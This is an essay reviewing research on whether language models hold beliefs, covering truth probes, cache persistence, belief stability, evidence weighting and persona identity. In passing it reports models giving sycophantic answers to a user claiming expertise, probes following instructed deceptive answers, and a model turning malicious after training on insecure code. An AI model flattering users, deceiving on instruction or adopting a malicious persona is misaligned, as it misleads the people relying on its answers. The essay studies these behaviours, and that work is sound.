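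Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found evidence for both shared and separate tags. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. Adding up separate tags wouldn't explain that, because each probe was trained on only one kind. But after the researchers removed the general directions from the activations, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and almost nothing else.

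When they steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions helped. On average these raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. If that holds more widely, no single pattern meets both the standard of uniformity and the standard of use. The effects are small, though, and the general direction was partly based on examples of flattery, which had little to do with the test's factual questions. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results also suggest the opposite.

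Uniformity fails more clearly on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on simple facts about cities did badly on these. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The second probe's score implies that the model must have had some information about which statements were correct, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter lists.

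Failures on arithmetic need a different interpretation. A probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" did much worse with two operations and worse still with three, and even probes trained on the hardest sums struggled. The model may not have worked out whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true by the end of the sentence. Most people likewise have no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until they do the calculation. A truth direction's failure on these sums is therefore no evidence against its working as a belief elsewhere.

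Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction, which for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. This change may matter less than it seems to, because Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary angles between directions are a poor guide to how well a probe will work on other data. Activations in their model vary along fewer than a hundred of its 8,192 dimensions, and the rest mostly add noise. When they gave more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary, the angle between two probes predicted almost exactly how well one would work on the other's data. But in Poulis and colleagues' experiment, adding the question also made the probes do much worse at some layers. The models in that experiment were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

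The evidence on coherence is more troubling. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements to test whether true and false were still separate at all, rather than whether an old probe carried over. In ten models from four families, separation generally got worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. It fell just as fast for questions the model normally answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own answers to "true or false?" got worse even faster than the probes did, so the problem wasn't only in how the probes read the activations.

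Negation didn't reduce the probes' performance in these tests, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were due to the probes and not to the model's representations. That doesn't quite follow, because the model could still be marking truth in two ways, and uniformity requires one. In the two-number model, a new probe trained only on negated statements would sort them perfectly, but it would find the direction (2, −4), while the old direction was (2, 4).

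Some typing errors make a sentence hard for anyone to read, and automatic translation can change its meaning. But a person who knows some history can usually judge a historical statement in Yoda's word order. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was the least robust by one measure, so larger size, which helps with negation, may not help with rewording. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many studies use artificial sentences unlike anything a model writes, which limits what those studies' results imply about the model's own text.

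### Truth, common opinion or the expected answer

Even a direction that met all four standards fairly well might track something other than what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann list many possibilities, including "true and commonly believed", "believed by most Westerners" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Most statements in the usual datasets can't be used to tell these properties apart from truth.

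Popular myths can test whether a probe tracks what a model believes or only what many documents say, if the model has learned that they are myths. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on the unaltered questions Haller and colleagues' probes separated true answers from false ones well above chance. But the probes were trained on other questions from the same set, so they may have learned how corrections of myths tend to be worded. A stricter test would train a probe only on uncontroversial facts and then check whether it marks "bulls hate the colour red" as false. Slocum and colleagues studied false facts implanted in models, and probes marked most of them as true, so such probes can follow what a model has absorbed even when it is wrong. A probe for belief should do this, but so would a probe that tracked only what many documents say.

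The direction may instead mark what would be right to say at this point in the text. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on facts about the real world also marked fictional truths, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", as true. Someone can agree with that sentence without believing that Frodo existed. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the readings of truth probes depend on the preceding sentences. This is compatible with belief, since people revise their beliefs on new evidence, but people also follow a story or accept a premise for the sake of argument without believing it.

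Ying and colleagues tried to separate truth from expectation by pairing true and false statements with an instruction to the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. This made the false statements the expected ones, and the researchers counted them as honest. A probe that tracked truth should have scored well below 0.5, and one that tracked the expected answer should have scored well above it. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which fits neither explanation alone. Other evidence favours expectation. Ying and colleagues cite Xianxuan Long and colleagues, who found that when a model was explicitly instructed to deceive, probes followed the answer it had been told to give.

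The same study included a test of flattery. The researchers first recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked the questions again, adding a note from a user who claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley and to believe that the answer was A. They called it sycophantic lying when the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths were close to chance at telling these switched answers from ones the model had kept.

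If the model still judged the answer to be wrong while giving it, the truth direction missed that judgment. But the model may have changed its mind, as a person sensibly might on hearing that a mathematician disagrees with them, and then there is no lie to detect. A probe trained on these cases did succeed, so something in the activations distinguishes them, but it could be that the model is giving way rather than that it still believes its first answer. To decide, one could ask the model for a consequence of each answer, or see which answer it relies on later. If it continues to calculate with its original answer, the case that it lied is much stronger.

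### Do these states answer to truth?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world and ask whether any of them could be beliefs. Truth is the standard for belief. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Nothing is wrong with imagining the same thing just because it is false.

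They argue that this standard doesn't apply to the states of a model that has only learned to predict text. As in the example of the bulls, a false state that improves the model's predictions is working as it should. So even an accurate inner model of the world wouldn't consist of beliefs. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they think later training that rewards truthful answers could change this. A camera that kept the model's states in line with its surroundings could also change it, as could training text that people had chosen *because* it was true.

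Levinstein and Herrmann had already answered a simpler argument, that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict text. Evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, and people track the truth anyway because doing so is useful. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that even if a text predictor might track the truth, its states wouldn't be *defective* when false. But the comparison with evolution is a problem for that claim too. If the standard for a state comes from the final goal of the process that produced it, human beliefs should be judged by whether they help people reproduce, and a false belief that helped someone have children wouldn't be defective. If the standard comes from the way the state normally contributes to that goal, human beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, but so can the states of a text predictor that does well by getting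 the facts right. Hofweber and colleagues need a reason to treat people and text predictors differently.

They also propose a way of measuring how strongly a model believes something that doesn't involve probes. We ask the model whether *p* is the case and compare the total probability it gives to ways of saying yes with the total for ways of saying no:

$$\text{credence}(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

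On the measure proposed by Hofweber and colleagues, a model that gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", with the rest going to evasions, has a credence of 0.75. A probe's output isn't a credence in this sense, because training fits the probe to the researchers' labels, whatever the model's own confidence. Comparing the two numbers would be a useful check on both. But as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, their measure fails when a model answers contrary to what it believes, which is when people would most like to use a probe.

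Probes can't settle whether truth is the standard a state should meet, and truth directions are already present before any training for truthfulness. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the flattery test before those stages and 0.62 after them. The later training was supposed to make truth the standard for the model's states, but it also rewards answers that people like, and it made flattery harder for the probes to recognise as false.

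## How long do a language model's activation patterns last, and do they keep their meaning?

Studies of truth directions mostly give a model one short statement at a time. In ordinary use, a model may read thousands of words of conversation before a claim, and those words can change how it processes the claim. Network A kept nothing from one input to the next, but a language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in its cache, so the transience argument should be reexamined for language models.

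### What the cache keeps

The model stores a token's keys and values in the cache when it processes that token, and can then use them when processing later tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words, leaves more than three gigabytes of stored activations.

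A language model keeps earlier activation patterns in a cache, which conflicts with two premises that Ramsey and colleagues relied on: that a network has only one pattern at a time, and that it loses the pattern for a proposition when its input changes. If you tell a model that a meeting is on Thursday and then discuss something else for an hour, the patterns it computed for your remark are still in the cache, along with thousands of others, and can affect its answer when you ask about the meeting.

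So the cache mainly weakens the argument from number, and only partly, because even the longest conversation covers a tiny part of what a person believes. The argument from duration still applies to beliefs that last for years, since the cache lasts only as long as the conversation.

Some cached patterns also stop being used before the conversation ends. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, five of every six attention layers reach back only 1,024 tokens (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). After another page or two of text, only the remaining layers can draw directly on your remark about the meeting.

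Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model uses what it stored earlier. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then asked it whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the researchers had started the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported this. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the request with those from another request, "Describe haggis", without changing the answer. The model stopped reporting the interference, and the probability of such a report fell below 1% on four of five topics. When the model had written the whole answer itself, the same swap made it report interference that hadn't happened. This occurred on all eight topics tested, though the timing of the swap sometimes mattered. The swaps could work even after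 the answer was finished.

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model had stored an intention to discuss a particular topic and later compared its answer with that intention. A simpler possibility is that the model only compared its answer with what now looked like the request, since the new cache entries came from a request for haggis. On either explanation, activations from earlier in the conversation affected the model long after it had computed them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model similarly relies on earlier tokens when it answers questions about what the characters in a story believe.

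But the model can't revise a cached pattern. If you say that the meeting has moved to Friday, the patterns for "Thursday" stay the same, because each token draws only on the tokens before it. The cache now holds patterns for both remarks, and to answer correctly, the model has to take both into account and give priority to the second. To find out how it interprets them at a given point, we have to look at the new patterns it computes there.

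### Facts that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed such new patterns from turn to turn in Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in its family. They used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", were unrelated to the conversation. Others were about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of conscious experience). At various points in a conversation, the researchers added a question followed by "Yes" or "No" and recorded the activations at that last word. Trying both answers let them see how the model represented even the one it wouldn't have given.

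They then trained a linear probe on generic questions to find a direction that separates factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin for a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\varphi(q_i, a_i^+) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers now lie further towards the "factual" side than the factual ones.

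The first direction the researchers found was easy to reverse. They told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer, and they added two examples, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin for science questions held out of the probe's training became negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. These directions may have tracked only which answer the situation called for, rather than facts or ethics. So the researchers trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, with the true answers still labelled as factual. The new direction had to mark "No" as the factual answer to the question about sound in space, whether or not the model was supposed to give that answer.

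The researchers used this more robust direction on two conversations. One, from an earlier paper, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and ended up describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both scripts to Gemma as if the model's lines were its own, although it had written neither.

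For generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of each conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as these accuracies show:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
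| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because people disagree about what the right answers to some of the questions about consciousness are.

The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the borrowed script didn't cause the reversal. False text in the context wasn't enough to cause it. The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed much less after a story about a language model becoming conscious than it did in the conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion version, possibly because the smallest model is worse at using a long context.

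In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers also extended the chakra conversation by one exchange, in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. This moved the readings partway back, but the margin for the chakra questions didn't become positive.

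### What has changed?

Patterns already in the cache stayed the same throughout, including those from the first turn of the chakra conversation. The reversal appeared in the new patterns that the model computed each time the researchers added a question. Strictly speaking, no individual pattern changed its meaning, but the same question and answer produced a pattern on one side of the direction early in the conversation and on the other side later.

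There are two ways to interpret this. The direction may still mark what the model takes to be true, and the model came to accept claims about chakras that it had earlier rejected. Or the direction may mark something else that normally coincides with the truth, such as what the speaker in this conversation would maintain. The direction can't simply have swapped "true" and "false", because the fact about sound in space would then have changed sides too. The opposite-day training doesn't rule out the second interpretation, because it made the direction insensitive to one way the expected answer can differ from the true one, and a conversation may make them differ in other ways.

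The scripted argument favours the second interpretation. A student who argues both sides of a motion in a practice debate doesn't change their mind with every speech. Lampinen and colleagues likewise think the changes reflect a role the model is playing more than a change in its knowledge or beliefs. The quick reversals are mainly evidence that a reading taken during one speech doesn't reveal a belief that lasts through the whole argument. The model could still be making brief judgments that change from one speech to the next.

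The effect of steering could also change over a conversation. The researchers steered with another direction, found in the activations just before the answer, that predicted a "Yes". Without a conversation, pushing along it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "Yes" less likely. The effect was much the same before and after the consciousness conversation. These results don't show that the model uses the direction that reversed in the main experiment, which Lampinen and colleagues couldn't easily test because they read it after the answer. They also point out that they tried only a few conversations, that asking the question may itself have changed the readings, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the reversal.

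*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports much smaller changes. Sturgeon and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, including Darwin. The model identified itself as the right character every time. It also asserted things the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A truth probe scored these claims as slightly truer than other false claims on the same topics, but still as false. The models, probes and claims in the two studies all differed, so it's hard to say why the results did. One likely reason is that the researchers told the model who it was, while in the chakra conversation the model's own lines had contained claims about chakras for several turns.

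Long conversations also change models' stated positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. When the researchers tested the same positions by asking for a choice of action instead of an opinion, the figures were 40.6% and 40.0%. The models sometimes changed their stated opinion without changing their action, and sometimes did the reverse, which is a good reason not to treat either measure alone as the belief.

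### Which claims hold up alongside others?

A conversation about chakras changed a language model's answers about chakras but left most of its answers about general facts unchanged. When a probe gives two claims the same score before a conversation, we can't use that score to predict which of them the conversation will change. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a second number that might help.

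Their starting point is a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On a simpler view, to believe something is just to consider it probable enough. Leitgeb adds that it must stay probable enough on the assumption of anything else that the person doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues turn this all-or-nothing condition into a fraction. Let *X* be the set of statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, including those on which it has no view, and let *t* be the threshold for belief. The graded stability of a believed statement *P* is

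$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other statements } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other statements in } X}$$

Suppose that *t* is 0.6 and that *X* contains five statements. The model believes that Oslo is in Norway, that Bergen is in Norway and that Paris is in France. It has no view on whether Oslo is in Sweden, or on whether the invented city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The probability that Oslo is in Norway might be 0.9 given the Bergen statement, 0.85 given the Paris statement, 0.3 given that Oslo is in Sweden and 0.7 given the Norminsk statement. Three of the four probabilities exceed 0.6, so the stability of the Oslo belief is 0.75. If the probability that Paris is in France stays above 0.6 given each of the other four statements, the stability of that belief is 1, even if the model was equally confident of both beliefs at the start.

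To estimate these probabilities, the researchers trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. The examples of "neither" were claims about invented things like Norminsk. They counted a statement as believed if "true" was the most likely class. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. For the conditional probabilities, they trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*."

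They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights on statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. They averaged the stability of each model's beliefs in each domain, and the median across models was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A statement's original probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models, though the correlations were modest, with medians from 0.23 to 0.31.

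A low score may not always mean that a belief is fragile. Most pairs of statements in these tests had little to do with each other. Learning where Lima is shouldn't make anyone less sure where Oslo is, so a perfectly rational believer would score close to 1 for nearly every belief about cities. Part of the shortfall may come from how the probe reads a long and slightly odd sentence. The scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. When Dies and colleagues used another method, the scores clustered near 1, although the order of the beliefs stayed somewhat similar.

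A behavioural test avoids some of these problems. The researchers matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. They measured how far the probability of the first answer moved at each step. For example, if it went from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.85 and then to 0.7, the average movement would be 0.1. The average movement was larger for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

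The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. In 24 of the 36 combinations, the margin of error included zero. The results suggest that stability is somewhat informative about how answers fare under pressure, but would be a poor guide to any single answer. High stability also isn't always good, because a false belief that survived every challenge would score very well.

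### The same prediction from different evidence

Two people can be equally confident of something and still respond quite differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose that you have seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and a friend has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If neither of you had any idea beforehand how biased the coin was, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses each of you should give the next toss a probability of heads of

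$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is 0.5 for both of you. If the next toss is heads, your probability should rise to 3/5, or 0.6, but your friend's only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the weight. (This sense of "weight" has nothing to do with a network's weights, so "evidence weight" is clearer here.) To measure it, they varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in *m* new tosses. If *a* is how strongly the final prediction depends on the old proportion, and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new one, the evidence weight is

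$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 16 × 4 = 64. The old belief therefore has the same weight as the 64 tosses that produced it.

The researchers tested each model with a full record of 64 tosses and with a summary that gave only the number of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat these as the same evidence. In cases where a model's two estimates differed by no more than 0.02, the researchers then added the same 16 new tosses to both the record and the summary. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary, and in the sixth, Qwen3-32B, it moved about equally far after both.

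Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, 64 coin tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and as 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also changed the count. In the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as about 25 when the question was about the next toss, but only 9 when it was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred.

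These errors nearly disappeared in the three models that the researchers allowed to reason in writing before answering. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total, even when they had miscounted. They treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether they saw a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 for both, though Opus always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as a record.

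### Where is the evidence kept?

Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the count of their evidence again each time they answer, using the text they can attend to, rather than keeping a running count. The estimate depends on how the text is laid out. Three of their experiments support this account.

In the first, they steered a model by changing its activations at the end of a record so that it gave the answer a different record would have produced. They tested this in two models with about 8 billion weights each. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change survived in one model and 24% in the other, while more than 40% of the effect of a real record survived. A neutral passage about a town library left the steered answer in place, so the new evidence, not just the extra text, removed the change.

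The second experiment tested whether the latest activations contain the evidence weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers copied the residual stream from the end of a long record into the end of a short one. The model's belief still had the weight of only about two tosses, the same as without the copying, compared with 21 after the long record.

For the third, they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses when it answered. The model had processed the last 16 while it could still attend to all the earlier ones, so their cached patterns could have summarized all 64. But the belief kept only about a third of its effect on the prediction and 29% of its evidence weight.

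Qwen3.8-27B depends less on the text than the other models do. When the researchers steered it at enough positions, 40% of the resulting change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 29% of the effect of a real record. Three-quarters of its layers keep a running state that the model updates with every token, instead of attending to earlier tokens. That design might explain the difference, but Qwen3.8-27B was the only model of this kind that they steered, and it also differs from the others in size and age. All these experiments used coin tosses, where the right answer is easy to calculate, and models may handle evidence for ordinary claims differently.

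### What one reading leaves out

A model's weights and its whole cache together determine the probabilities it would give after any further text, and these results don't contradict that. But a probe usually reads the activations at only one token, and a prediction contains even less information. Two states can match on both and still respond differently to the next 16 tosses.

On a dispositional account, that is a difference in belief. If you and your friend both say that a coin is fair, but one more toss would weaken your confidence and not your friend's, your attitudes to the coin differ slightly. A representationalist could say that you both have the same belief with different support. But a theory of what either of you will do next still has to include that support, and the copying experiment suggests that the model's latest activations don't contain it.

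A researcher can copy a language model's cache at any point, add different evidence to each copy and compare what the model then says or represents. The original reading couldn't show this. A person is hard to test this way, because the first test changes what they know.

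## Would the belief belong to the model, to one conversation or to a role?

Suppose a researcher copies a conversation's cache, then tells one copy that a meeting is on Thursday and the other that it is on Friday. The copies will give different answers about the meeting, although both use the same weights. We could say that one believer now has contradictory beliefs, or that there are two believers. Until we decide between these descriptions, we can't say how long either belief lasts.

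There are three main candidates for what would hold the belief. The model's weights outlast every conversation. An instance, which is the model running on one particular context, lasts only as long as that context. A role, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate, can recur in thousands of instances, and one instance can change roles partway through.

The model, the conversation and the role can each have a different belief about the same fact. Suppose a model learned in training that a certain bridge is open. In one conversation, a user mentions that a storm closed the bridge this morning, then asks the model to speak as a ferryman from 1890, before the bridge existed. The ferryman says that his boat is the only way across the river. Judging by what the model would say in a new conversation, it believes that the bridge is open. The instance of the model in this conversation believes that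 the bridge is closed, and would say so if the user ended the role-play. The ferryman believes that there is no bridge. The model's belief lasts until someone retrains it, and the instance's belief lasts until the conversation ends. The ferryman's belief stops when the role-play ends, but it returns whenever someone asks for the ferryman again.

The answer affects the transience argument. If the believer is the instance, a belief that lasts for the whole conversation lasts as long as the believer does. Patterns in the cache would then persist long enough to be beliefs about what the user has said, such as the belief that the storm closed the bridge.

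### What people talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues for a candidate close to the instance. The paper begins with the hundreds of emails he has received from people who have come to see a language model as at least a colleague. Many say that a new being, which Chalmers calls "Aura", has gradually emerged from their conversations and has beliefs and projects of its own.

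Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's reasons for thinking that people who chat with a language model aren't talking to the model itself. A model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts for any single description to fit. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each machine may be handling many conversations at once.

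Chalmers identifies the user's conversational partner with a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before, much as a person's memories pass from one day to the next. He prefers this to the remaining candidate, a single instance on whatever hardware it runs, because some services switch between models during a conversation, and he doesn't think the user is then talking to someone new.

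Chalmers credits threads only with "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the definition: a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Chalmers admits, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the flat.

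Beckmann and Butlin accept most of this but think that switching to a different model means switching to a different mind. One model can't use another's keys and values, so the new model has to process the whole text again and build its own cache. Suppose the switch comes while the first model is writing a line of verse that it plans to end with "rabbit". The new model receives only the words written so far, and may end the line with "habit" instead.

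In the bridge example, the new model would read about the storm and could represent the bridge as closed, so that belief might survive the switch, though in a different internal state. Beliefs from training are less likely to survive. If the second model's training data ended before the bridge opened, the thread would lose its background knowledge of the bridge between messages. A switch could replace many of the thread's standing beliefs at once, which would be strange for a believer and is a reason to treat the instance, rather than the thread, as the believer.

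When a conversation moves to another machine running the same model, the new machine usually rebuilds the cache from the text and gets the same activations as before, apart from tiny rounding differences. So the pattern for the closed bridge may disappear on one machine and reappear on the other. Beckmann and Butlin allow that this could be one instance with interruptions or a series of instances. On a dispositional account, the interruption hardly matters, because the instance would still have said that the bridge was closed whenever the user asked. A representationalist who identifies the belief with the pattern in the cache has to say that the belief briefly stopped existing.

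The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even one conversation contains no lasting believer, because only the text and the weights connect one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides far more connections. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on

$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

separate links to earlier tokens. But the text and the weights are enough to rebuild all these links, as a change of machine shows, so Birch could answer that they add nothing new. The more persuasive part of the reply is that some of the links carry states that guide later words, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit".

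### Actors and characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as playing roles. As Beckmann and Butlin explain this view, the model can play a huge range of characters, which are short-lived products of the performance. The model itself isn't much like an individual agent. The ferryman's remark about the river would then be like an actor's line, which expresses what the character thinks without committing the actor to anything.

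A further question is whether the character has a mind. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) call people "illusionists" if they say that the character has no mind and that users project one onto it. They count Birch as an illusionist.

Congdon objects to talk of quasi-beliefs for a related reason. Telling a model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once, and Congdon thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about the text. But people's assertions also reverse when they act in a play. The objection therefore depends on whether the prompt changes anything besides what the model says, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model speaking as a historical figure still represented that figure's false claims as false, whereas the conversation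 about chakras reversed the readings.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from more superficial roles. They use "persona" only for a stable set of dispositions that fits a coherent character and that the model can return to. By this definition, the helpful assistant is a persona, but Darwin is only a role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, similarly propose that models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, users interact with something like a character in a story that the model generates.

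One reason to believe in personas is an accidental finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as whom it would invite to dinner. Versions trained on secure code did not. The code examples are unlikely to have taught the model how an evil person would answer such questions, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the training moved it towards a character that its weights could already produce. Christina Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models played 275 roles. It took four directions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

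These findings suggest two more candidates for the believer. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. A chat in which the assistant gradually turns into Aura would then contain two believers, one after the other. Chalmers considered this way of dividing conversations and said the results would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified". The other candidate is whatever in the model produces a given persona, in every conversation where it appears. On this view, a user who lost their account and later coaxed the same model back into the role of Aura would be talking to the same Aura as before.

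The first view has trouble with memory. When Aura takes over, the cache still holds everything from the assistant's part of the conversation, so Aura would come into existence with somebody else's memories. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin illustrates how much a persona depends on the cache. They had Qwen 3 32B process a conversation in which it had become Aura, then slightly shifted the cached keys and values for its own earlier words towards the assistant. They asked it "who are you?" ten times. Although the text of the conversation was the same in both cases, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a language model every time with it.

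The second view has trouble with contradictions. If two users told Aura incompatible things about a recent event in separate conversations, Aura would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that Aura's beliefs differ between parallel conversations. That makes the contradiction less worrying, but it also means we can't say what Aura believes about the event without saying which conversation we mean. We therefore still have to attribute beliefs based on what a user supplies to the instance.

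Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman attribute beliefs to the instance. They are interpretationists, so they count something as a believer if we can predict it well by treating it as rational and giving it a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman think this works for instances but not for whole models. They expect an instance to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt adds. Beckmann and Butlin object that a persona such as Aura can emerge from a conversation without instructions and want different things, so an interpreter who keeps track of personas will predict more.

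We may not need a single answer. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. We should look at what nearly all of a model's instances have in common if we want to predict what a new user will hear about kangaroos, but at the individual instance if we want to predict whether this conversation will send someone over the closed bridge.

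### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some evidence about how similar the beliefs of different instances are, although their main question was whether it helps to credit models with beliefs at all. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judged whether a player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, they read a description of a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

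For each case, Smolin and Wilder used 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the thing was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who gives the disease a probability of *p* expects to gain

$$rp - (1-p)$$

points, which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* is 2, they should accept when *p* is above a third. Other prompts led to the same cutoff by different wording, for example by making a missed case twice as costly as a needless test.

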